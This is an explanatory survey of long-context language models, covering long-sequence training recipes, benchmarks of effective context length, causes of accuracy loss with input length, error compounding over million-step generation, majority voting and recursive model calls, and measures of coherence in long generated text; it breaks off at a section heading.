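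Packing short documents into long training sequences doesn't give a model long-range dependencies to learn from. DeepSeek-V4's training sequences can combine documents from several sources, and a mask stops attention from crossing from one document to another. A million-token sequence of short documents might therefore contain no dependency longer than a few thousand tokens. For this reason, DeepSeek made a particular effort to collect long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports.

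Developers usually train on short sequences first and add longer ones near the end. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that language models in practical use are trained at the longer lengths rather than left to extrapolate. This applies even to linear attention layers. They have no positional encoding to adapt, but they must learn to retain more associations for longer. NVIDIA describes three such recipes in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The table compares them with those of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, DeepSeek and Subquadratic.

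| Model | Sequence lengths | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI | 8,192, then 32,768, then 262,144 | 17.5 trillion, 50 billion, 240 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4,000, then 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million | 32 to 33 trillion in total |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, long phase | 524,288 mixed with 4,096 | 121 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super, long phase | 1,048,576, then alternating with 4,096 | 34 billion, 17 billion |
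| Nemotron 3 Ultra, long phase | 1,048,576 in 92% of updates, otherwise 4,096 | 33 billion |
| SubQ 1.1 Small, extension | 262,000, then 512,000, 1 million and 2 million | about 1 trillion more on long material |

The long-context training phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra comes to about 29,000 full-length sequences. NVIDIA mixed in short sequences because training only on long ones slightly lowered scores on short tasks.

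Gradually lengthening the training sequences may matter less than it seems. NVIDIA saw no need for intermediate lengths when it extended Nemotron 3 Nano from 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and AliceAI's developers found that a longer stage at 32,768 tokens didn't substantially improve long-context scores. But training on shorter sequences takes less compute, which is a good reason to do most of the training on them.

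Synthetic tasks supply some of the missing dependencies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes inserting questions and answers into a long document so that the model must use information from far back. Its developers extended the context in four phases, from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. In the first three phases, they could not find enough documents with images at the required lengths. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA devoted 20 percent of the long-context phase to questions about documents and 1 percent to synthetic retrieval.

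### What training at length can repair

A fairly short stage of training on longer sequences can repair the worst failures. *Think Twice* (2026) describes Metis-1.6 Logos, which was trained first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on 18 billion tokens of long documents, in sequences of up to 163,840. Before the second stage, its loss near the end of 131,072-token documents was 5.69 nats per token with the full context and 1.71 with a short one, so the extra text made its predictions much worse. Afterwards, the losses were 1.50 and 1.70, so the extra text helped. Its accuracy at retrieving a hidden fact at that length rose from 20 percent to 69 percent after 12 billion tokens but was 67 percent after 18 billion, so the last 6 billion apparently didn't help with retrieval.

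Training at the target length doesn't guarantee good retrieval at that length. Evon v3.3, the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), has no positional encoding and was trained directly on 131,072-token sequences, but its score for exact retrieval fell from 95.9 at 8,000 tokens to 14.0 at 128,000. Nemotron 3 Nano, whose architecture Evon inherits, scored 74 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. The two tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Evon's low score comes mainly from its training rather than from softmax.

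The margin required by softmax grows with ln n, while a given network's scores are bounded, and training cannot change this. But the growth is slow. Going from a million steps to a billion adds only 6.9 to the margin, and the widest ranges measured in Gemma already exceed what a million steps requires. A more immediate difficulty is that longer texts contain more near matches. A novel of a million tokens may have dozens of boatmen, and if a head's query scores another boatman above Joost, sharpening will not help. Better queries and keys would help, and a model can learn them, provided that its training data include cases where it must tell such characters apart over long distances.

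## How well models use what lies far back in their context

A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a given task to a stated standard. Unlike the context window, which is fixed, it varies with the task and the standard. The RULER benchmark, created by NVIDIA researchers in 2024, has a pass mark of 85.6 percent, the score of Llama 2 7B on inputs of 4,000 tokens. A version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window scored 93.2 at 32,000 tokens, 87.0 at 64,000 and 81.2 at 128,000, so its effective context length was 64,000. It would have been 128,000 with a pass mark of 80 and 32,000 with a pass mark of 90. Changing the task can affect the effective length even more.

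### Loss by position

The easiest way to benefit from distant text is to predict the next token slightly better. In its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, Google measured average loss up to each position in long documents and code. This average kept falling up to a million tokens in documents and ten million in code. For documents it closely followed a power law, so each doubling of the context brought a smaller gain than the last. This is good evidence for sense (b), that distant context improves prediction, at the million-step length claimed in 2019.

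A lower loss late in a book doesn't prove that a model is using the earlier chapters, because the last chapters may be easier to predict for other reasons. A cleaner test is to score the same tokens twice, once with a long context and once with a short one. In the earlier example of Metis-1.6 Logos, the long context lowered the loss by 0.2 nats per token.

An average gain of 0.2 nats per token from longer context could mean a gain of 0.2 on every token, or 4 on one token in twenty and nothing on the rest. The second is probably closer, since Vakilian and colleagues found that most predictions need only the last hundred tokens or so. In 2024, Fang and colleagues picked out the tokens that a model predicted much better with long context than with short, and computed perplexity on those alone. Across models, this measure correlated with scores on a long-context benchmark at −0.96, far more strongly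 than ordinary perplexity did. How well a model uses distant context is therefore best judged on the few tokens that need it.

### What word matching can solve

In the simplest retrieval test, a long text contains one sentence such as "The ferryman's licence number is 48213", and the question asks for the ferryman's licence number. The question shares several words with that sentence and few with any other, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Adobe researchers, avoids this overlap. The text might mention that a character lives beside the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 percent on short inputs to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens.

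Most of RULER's tasks are variants of the simple test. A harder one assigns a number to a variable (X1 = 12345), then much later sets X2 = X1, and later still X3 = X2. The model must list every variable equal to 12345. It can find each link by matching names, but only after finding the one before it. RULER also includes tasks that involve counting common words, but *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced these in its own benchmark because leading models already scored near the maximum on them.

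Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), a test from OpenAI, uses a long artificial conversation. The user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times, with many other requests in between, and then ask the model to reproduce the third poem. The model can find all eight poems by matching words, but it must also use their order to identify the third.

In GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, the input is a long list of arrows between nodes, such as A→B, D→B, B→C and C→E. Some questions ask for a node's parents. The parents of B are A and D, which the model can find by looking for every arrow that ends in B. Other questions ask for a breadth-first search, such as finding the nodes exactly two steps from A. The model must first find B and then look for arrows that start there, which lead to C. In a large graph, each step can produce many new nodes to look up. The score, F1, penalizes both missing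 and wrong nodes.

Effective context length depends heavily on the task, as the two question types show. According to Agentpedia, a website that summarized an Anthropic system card from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parent questions in million-token graphs but 79.4 on breadth-first search. Its search score at 256,000 tokens was 91.1. By RULER's pass mark, its effective context length would be at least a million tokens for finding parents but less than a million for searching, even though both tasks use the same kind of list as input.

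Word matching helps least on tasks that require aggregating information across a whole corpus. A typical task is to count how many of several dozen companies report basic earnings per share above their diluted earnings per share. Matching can locate the phrase in each report, but the model still has to read the two numbers, compare them and keep count across all the reports.

### Twenty-six models up to a million tokens

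ATLAS, published in May 2026 by researchers at Meituan and Fudan University, tests eight abilities with 6,438 items. Three are "foundational": retrieval (MRCR with eight matching replies), aggregation, and multi-step reasoning (GraphWalks). Four are applications: answering questions from a large set of passages, learning a classification from examples in the prompt, understanding code, and remembering long conversations. Huang and colleagues tested these seven at lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to a million, except for code, which starts at 32,000. For the eighth, holistic assessment, they used two benchmarks of realistic documents at their original lengths.

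For each of the first seven abilities, the score up to a given length is the average height of the curve of accuracy against length:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

Here s(ℓ) is the score at length ℓ. A score for the scope up to a million tokens therefore includes results at shorter lengths, but lengths above 128,000 tokens have 88 percent of the weight. The composite is the harmonic mean of the foundational, application and holistic scores, which penalizes a model for weakness in any of the three.

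The composite score fell by an average of 24.3 percent when the scope widened from 128,000 to a million tokens. The declines ranged from 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

| Model | Composite to 128K | Composite to 1M | Foundational to 128K | Foundational to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 | 66.3 |
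| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.7, no reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 43.4 | 16.9 |

The average score fell partly because some models couldn't accept the full input. If a text was too long for a model's window, the test software cut out the middle. GLM-4.7 has a window of about 200,000 tokens, and its single-length composite score dropped from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. GPT-5.2, whose fall from fourth place to eighth is one of the paper's main examples, has a 400,000-token window. These models never received much of the distant context, so their scores are poor evidence of how well they would use it.

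The seven models that scored highest at the wider scope all accept about a million tokens. Their foundational scores fell by an average of 21.6 percent, with declines ranging from 12 percent for GPT-5.5 to 31 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their composite scores fell by an average of 12.5 percent, which understates the problem because the composite includes a holistic score that is the same at both scopes.

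Retrieval was among the most fragile abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 84.96 to 49.67. Given the weights, the score must have averaged about 45 between 128,000 and a million tokens. In the comparison mentioned earlier, DeepSeek reported a score of 76.3 for the same model on MRCR at a million tokens. Much of the difference may come from how answers were scored. OpenAI's scoring program gives partial credit for a nearly correct copy, whereas Huang and colleagues required an exact match. They also used only the hardest version of the test.

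Scores on learning from examples hardly fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.32 on this task over the full range and GPT-5.2 scored 97.96, even though GPT-5.2 could process less than half of the longest prompts. The examples are largely redundant, so a model can learn the classification from only some of them. A high score on this task at a million tokens is therefore not evidence that a model uses a million tokens. GLM-5's question-answering score fell by 80.6 percent and its score on learning from examples did not fall, as one would expect if truncation had removed the passages with the answers and left enough examples.

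Models that reason at length before answering declined less as a group. The composite fell by less than 25 percent for 11 of the 15 configurations with reasoning, while the falls for the 11 without reasoning ranged from 19.8 to 60.5 percent. However, stronger models are also more likely to have a reasoning mode, so the three models tested in both modes give a fairer comparison. Reasoning raised the composites of all three at both scopes, but it reduced the relative fall only for Kimi-K2.5, from 32 to 27 percent. The fall was larger with reasoning for Qwen3.5 (23 percent, against 20 without) and GLM-5 (31 percent, against 25). Reasoning therefore improves accuracy on long inputs, but it doesn't reliably slow the decline in accuracy as inputs get longer.

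A model's performance on one ability also doesn't predict its performance on another very well. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th on the foundational tasks and 6th on the applications. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between retrieval and code was only 0.07, so retrieval scores are almost no help in choosing a model to work on a large codebase.

### Questions about a whole corpus

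*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested aggregation on real documents, mainly financial reports, university data and property records. To produce the correct answers, the Alibaba team used language models to extract the relevant figures from each document, put the figures in a table and ran database queries on it. The tested model got only the original documents and a question. There were 329 questions for each of four corpus sizes, and the largest corpora averaged 7.8 million tokens.

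For the two largest sizes, Lu and colleagues tried two methods that don't require fitting the whole corpus in the context window. A retrieval system splits the corpus into passages and gives the model only those that best match the question. A memory agent reads the corpus in chunks, updates a fixed-size set of notes after each one, and answers from the notes alone. All scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent correct.

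| Corpus | Reads everything | Memory agent | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K tokens | 80.19 | 67.58 | 55.85 |
| 1M | 50.73 | 44.95 | 17.38 |
| 4M | – | 22.14 | 2.43 |
| 10M | – | 11.13 | 1.20 |

Lu and colleagues present memory agents as the more robust approach. The agents clearly beat retrieval, but reading the whole corpus worked better at both sizes where it was possible. The retrieval scores for the largest corpora also reflect the set-up more than retrieval in general. In seven of the eight combinations of subject and size at 4 and 10 million tokens, the system retrieved fewer passages than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible.

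The drop from 80 to 51 percent could come from the larger task as well as from a failure to use distant context. The million-token corpora are 9.8 times as long as the small ones, so they have roughly ten times as many figures to read, and even a model that read every document equally well at any distance would score lower on them. If every error came from misreading some document, and the risk were the same and independent for each, 80 percent accuracy on the small corpora would imply 0.80 to the power of 9.8, or about 11 percent, on the large ones. Gemini did far better than that, but the calculation exaggerates the expected drop, because some errors surely come from misunderstanding the question, which doesn't get worse with more documents.

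GraphWalks has the same problem, because its graph grows with the input. MRCR avoids it, at least in the version with eight matching replies at every length, so the decline in its retrieval scores is better evidence that length itself makes a task harder.

Lu and colleagues' method for producing the answers also suggests a way to avoid the difficulty. Their models extracted figures from one document at a time, and a system that builds a table of these figures and then queries it doesn't need a long context window for these questions. Human checkers agreed with 94 percent of the extractions in one sample and 99 percent in another, and different checkers who reviewed the disagreements sided with the models every time.

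### Why accuracy falls with length

As a context grows, attention weight spreads over more steps, and near matches can outscore the right one. Chroma, which makes search software for AI systems, tested near matches in its 2025 study "Context Rot". It hid an answer in essays or research papers of various lengths, added near matches as distractors, and gave the text to 18 models. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and a distractor gave advice from a college professor instead. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss tended to grow with the length of the text.

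In a second experiment in the study, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and the models generally found the answer more often. Shuffling leaves every competing sentence in place, so distractors can't be the whole explanation. The order or coherence of the text must also matter. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding, since its product helps customers put less text into the prompt, but the effect of distractors fits the theory and is easy to check.

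Du and colleagues found in 2025 that longer inputs can hurt a model's performance even when it can retrieve everything it needs. They added irrelevant material to short problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and separately checked that the models could recite the relevant text exactly. Performance still fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, at lengths well within the models' advertised context windows. It also fell when the added material was only blank space, and when the relevant text came immediately before the question.

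Du and colleagues masked the added tokens so that the model could attend only to the relevant ones, and performance still dropped. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so neither distractors nor diluted attention can explain this drop. But the relevant tokens were still in shifted positions, and the test covered only open models because it requires access to a model's internals. The result may therefore reflect how those models handle unfamiliar positions rather than a general effect of length. Du and colleagues partly remedied the problem by having the model recite the relevant text before solving the problem, which puts that text close to the answer. This improved GPT-4o's RULER scores by up to 4 percent.

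A third explanation concerns how much information can pass from one part of the input to another. Schnabel and colleagues at Microsoft formalized it in 2025 as the bounded attention prefix oracle. They split the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The later part of the computation has access to the whole suffix, but receives from the prefix only a message of *a* bits, computed without using the suffix, and up to *b* individual tokens, which can be chosen based on the suffix. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough to solve it for every split and every input length.

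Looking up one item is easy because it requires only a single token from the prefix. Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros is hard because processing the suffix may require the exact number of ones in the prefix. If the prefix has 500,000 symbols, that number can take 500,001 values, so passing it to the suffix takes 19 bits, and the number of bits grows with the input. Deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph is also hard, because the part of the path in the suffix determines which connections in the prefix matter. Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that answered immediately, and found that they did well on the easy problems but failed on the hard ones, even with fairly short inputs.

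Nineteen bits is very little, though, since a single vector inside a large model has thousands of numbers and could hold the count many times over. The theory can explain failures on short inputs only if we also assume that models reliably pass on just a few bits. It doesn't predict how many bits, or the length at which a given model should fail.

The limit also applies only when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. Schnabel and colleagues proved that writing out these steps can turn any hard problem of this kind into a series of easy ones. In breadth-first search, for example, the model can list the nodes it has reached after each round and then look up their arrows. This is consistent with the higher scores of reasoning models in ATLAS, but finding each arrow in a million tokens is still difficult.

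### Where current models stand

Some results from spring 2026 are already out of date. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 on breadth-first search in million-token graphs, and Mythos 5 overtook it in June with 79.4. The three leaders in ATLAS, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, are no longer their developers' best models. CorpusQA's million-token scores are even more out of date because they come from 2025 models, so a current model would probably score well above 51 percent.

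Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both accept about a million tokens, but comparisons of the newest models concentrate on other abilities. Anthropic's page comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lists 14 benchmarks, none of which tests long context. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* combines nine tests but leaves out AA-LCR, the company's own test of reasoning over long documents. These comparisons therefore don't establish whether the three models still show the decline that Huang and colleagues measured in their predecessors.

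Anthropic has also changed how it tests long context. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both report only ProgramBench under long context. In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and must write code that behaves the same way. The model works in five episodes, each with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens, and continues from the code left by the previous episode. Opus 5 passed 83 percent of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93 percent after the fifth. Opus 4.8 went from 80 to 90 percent.

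Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding because the episodes can fill the whole window and the work resembles what customers do. The test is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the use of distant context. The model can reopen a file instead of remembering it, and its improvement between episodes came after its context was reset, with its earlier progress preserved in the code. The same issue arises with Fable 5, which Anthropic says stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes. Since the window holds only one million tokens, part of that ability must come from what the model writes down.

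Subquadratic's score of 92.6 percent on RULER at 4 million tokens is more specific about length, but a model can solve most of RULER's tasks by matching words. A current model's score on MRCR with exact marking, or on breadth-first search at the same length, would be more informative.

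## Do small errors add up over a million generated steps?

When a model generates a million tokens, each one it samples becomes part of the context for the rest, mistakes included. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing critic of language models, argues that this dooms autoregressive generation. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, errors are independent, and the model can't undo them. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

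$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | Chance of no error in a million steps | Length at which the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 693,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 69 million |

The formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small gain on a benchmark but multiplies the feasible length by ten. However, Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still considers large language models essentially a dead end.

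### Testing the premises

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the premises describe real systems. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The size of e also depends on what counts as an error. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so e is the chance that a token leaves no good continuation, which is much smaller than the chance that it differs from some reference text. In *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter tries to derive the exponential decline from the fact that if a model's distribution differs even slightly from that of human text, its long outputs will typically be exponentially less probable under the human distribution than real human texts of the same length. But the same would be true of two novelists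 with slightly different habits, so this decline in probability doesn't imply that the model's text turns into nonsense.

Errors are also unevenly distributed, since most tokens are easy and a few decisive ones, such as a digit in a calculation, carry most of the risk. This unevenness alone doesn't make a clean sequence more likely. If all the risk lies in 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 each, the average over a million tokens is still one in a million, and the chance of a clean sequence is still 37 percent. If it all lies in one token that the model always gets wrong, the average is the same and the chance is zero. A clean sequence becomes more likely when errors occur together. A model that averages one error per million tokens but makes them in bursts of 100 would produce a clean sequence about 99 percent of the time.

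The weakest premise is that errors are permanent. A model can't delete a token it has generated, but it can write that the last line was wrong and continue from a corrected version. Reasoning models often do this, and another LessWrong commenter considers it a complete refutation of LeCun. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery at each step. If the chance of going off track is e and the chance of recovering is r, the long-run share of steps spent off track is

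$$\frac{e}{e+r}$$

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this is about 1 percent, however long the sequence is. Miranda has not yet reported any measurements. Recovery also depends on the task. An agent writing a program can fix a bug it introduced an hour ago, especially if a test reveals it, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database can't restore it.

### Continuing its own text

An error can also make later errors more likely, a problem researchers call exposure bias. In training, a language model always continues real text, but in generation it continues its own output. A mistake can therefore lead to a context unlike anything in the training data.

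How much small errors add up should depend on whether the model's training data include examples of recovering from them. The LessWrong commenter who made the argument about probabilities also suggests that grammar may never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text. Recovery should be harder when generating scientific papers, since their authors remove failed attempts before publication.

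In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), Braverman, Chen and colleagues measured the problem using entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word. On real text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7, as if it were choosing among about 24 equally likely words. On its own long outputs, the equivalent number was 61.2. This number also rose for the three other networks they tested, so the generated text became more random as it went on. Braverman and colleagues proved that good one-step prediction does little to limit this rise in the worst case. For a million words, their guarantee sets no useful limit even if the model's loss is within a millionth of a nat per word of the best possible.

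*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Entropy still rose during generation, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. On Wikipedia articles and stories, larger models were barely better than smaller ones.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. A model has seen some words only once in training, and if it happens to generate one, it doesn't know how to continue. When word frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the chance of generating such a word after training on m words falls in proportion to

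$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For computer code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data reduces the chance tenfold. For ordinary text, α is about 1, and more data hardly reduces it. The measured trends roughly agree with these estimates.

These results are for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and for samples of at most 1,024 tokens. The models people use have lower entropy, because developers fine-tune them to follow instructions and often suppress improbable tokens during sampling. Both practices make long outputs more stable but less varied. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy, which tends to make text repetitive.

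Longer texts from newer models also differ from human writing, though they don't degenerate into noise. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measured how often strings of characters recur in 100 stories by GPT-5, averaging about 600,000 characters each, and in human-written books of similar length. The results suggest that GPT-5 reuses earlier phrases less than human authors do, and that its stories resemble each other more in this respect. Her measure treats each text as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the writing gets worse from beginning to end.

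### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running sum. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct sum after both is −18.

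All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn when they answered without reasoning. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of the runs. Looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers caused almost no errors when tested separately, but the models struggled to do both while keeping track of the sum.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no more resistant to wrong answers in the history, perhaps because they are better at continuing any pattern in the context,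 including mistakes.

Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward correct results instead of the most likely continuation. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context helped models without reasoning, and is safe here because the model needs only the latest sum. Telling models to recheck their earlier work was less successful because the checks used up the context window and introduced new errors.

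The same problem seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined a set of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48 percent of them, depending on the benchmark, involved an agent building on or repeating its earlier mistakes. They caution that such judgments are subjective.

They also tested how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 additions, and its chance of adding a million numbers correctly would be below 10⁻⁴⁴. Current models are surely better than these 2025 ones, but a 99 percent chance would require an error rate about 10,000 times lower than GPT-5's.

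### A million moves without an error

Catching errors may be easier than preventing them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, one fewer than the number of steps in Child and colleagues' longest sequence. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

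Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program inserted into the next prompt. For each move, the program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, above one half, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the vote is correct with probability

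$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, its chance of completing the million-move puzzle without an error is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. Errors still compound, but voting with a large enough lead makes them so rare that the compounding has little effect.

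Voting works best when each call produces one move. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, most answers would contain a mistake, and correct ones would be too rare to win a vote quickly. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

With a required lead of three votes, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It made more than three million calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode.

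Voting also requires that separate answers to the same question rarely contain the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

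Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped very little. In one of their tests, the model had to add two numbers per turn without reasoning and was usually wrong, so the majority vote was usually wrong too. Their votes also came from models that saw the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes, whereas each Hanoi prompt contained only a position that had already won a vote.

The Hanoi result shows that a system built on autoregressive generation can succeed at a million steps. But it provides very little evidence about self-attention over a million steps, because each call had a short context. The call for move 900,000 would have been the same if the puzzle had started from the position just before that move. The method depends on the position of the 20 disks containing everything about the past that matters. A running sum can likewise be continued from its current total, but a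 novel has no such compact state.

The model also didn't have to devise the strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the ability to carry out a plan. They leave open how many important problems can be broken into such small steps.

### Summaries and recursive calls

For tasks without a compact state, an agent can approximate one by summarising its history. When that history nearly fills the context window, the model replaces the older material with a summary, which lets the agent work for much longer than the window would otherwise allow. The summary may also omit failed attempts, which probably helps for the same reason that removing old turns helped with the running sum.

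However, the model must select what to keep before it is clear which details later steps will need. If a summary of the first 200,000 steps of a novel leaves out Joost, the ferryman in the earlier example, no attention mechanism can find his name in the context at step 1,000,000. An error in a summary is also hard to detect once the original is gone.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) avoids this loss by keeping the original text outside the context window, as a variable in a Python session. The main model initially sees only information about that variable, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to examine it. The code can call other models on parts of the text and save their answers in other variables. To list every boatman in a novel, for example, the main model could write a loop that sends each chapter to another model, collects the names and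 removes duplicates. The main model can also assemble its final answer in a variable, so the answer can be longer than the output limit.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a related design in which a model can call itself on a subproblem. Each call attends only to its own text, however long the whole computation is, and returns only its answer to the call that started it.

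The table gives scores for systems built on GPT-5, which then had a context window of 272,000 tokens. Deep research questions require combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents. Aggregation questions depend on nearly every line of the input, and pair questions depend on nearly every pair of entries.

| Method | Deep research, 6–11M tokens | Aggregation, 131K | Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 0 (does not fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
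| Agent that summarises | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Python session, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Python session, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the deep research questions, keeping the text outside the context window mattered most. The coding agent did slightly better than the recursive systems, and calls to other models added little. The agent that summarised did much worse, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote its summaries to save money.

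Recursion made a larger difference on the pair questions, though there were only 20 of them. GPT-5 failed almost completely even though the input filled only about an eighth of its window. The summarising agent scored equally low, but an input this short would not have forced it to summarise, so its score is not evidence about summaries. A program can loop through every pair, so the models only have to interpret individual entries.

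The gains also depend on the model. With Qwen3-Coder, one level of calls scored 44.7 on deep research, below the 46.0 without calls but above the 38.0 for summarising.

Claude Opus 5, one of the agents of 2026, shows that errors don't inevitably build up as an agent writes more. Its score on ProgramBench, the coding test described earlier, rose by ten percentage points between the first episode and the fifth. The test judges only the finished program, so the agent could repair its earlier mistakes. This result again depends on the whole system, because the code, rather than the context, preserved the progress between episodes.

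## Coherence in long generated text

Researchers can check a finished program by running hidden tests on it, but they have no equivalent test for a novel. Global coherence in prose covers facts, plan, theme and structure, and no single measurement captures them all. Researchers therefore test these parts separately, and a text can pass any one of the tests and still be incoherent as a whole.

Loops are the easiest failure to detect. The model repeats a phrase or paragraph until it reaches the output limit, and a program can find this by searching for repeated strings. This search would miss a story in which a ferryman crosses the river, worries about his licence and goes home in every chapter, if the wording changed each time. It would also flag deliberate repetition, such as the refrain of a ballad.

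Facts and names should stay consistent throughout a long text. A character who drowns in chapter 3 of a novel, for example, shouldn't be alive in chapter 30. But a simple count of contradictions will favour novels in which little happens, because if nobody moves house, marries or dies, later chapters have almost nothing to contradict.

If the user has stated a plan, a grader can check whether the text follows it. For example, a user might request a 40-chapter novel with a theft in chapter 5 and a confession in chapter 38. A novel can follow this plan even if none of the 32 chapters in between gives the thief a motive.

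Long human texts also have statistical regularities, such as how often phrases recur, but a text can have them and still be incoherent. Reversing the order of a good novel's chapters makes the plot nonsensical but leaves the frequency of nearly every phrase unchanged.

### How much the makers allow

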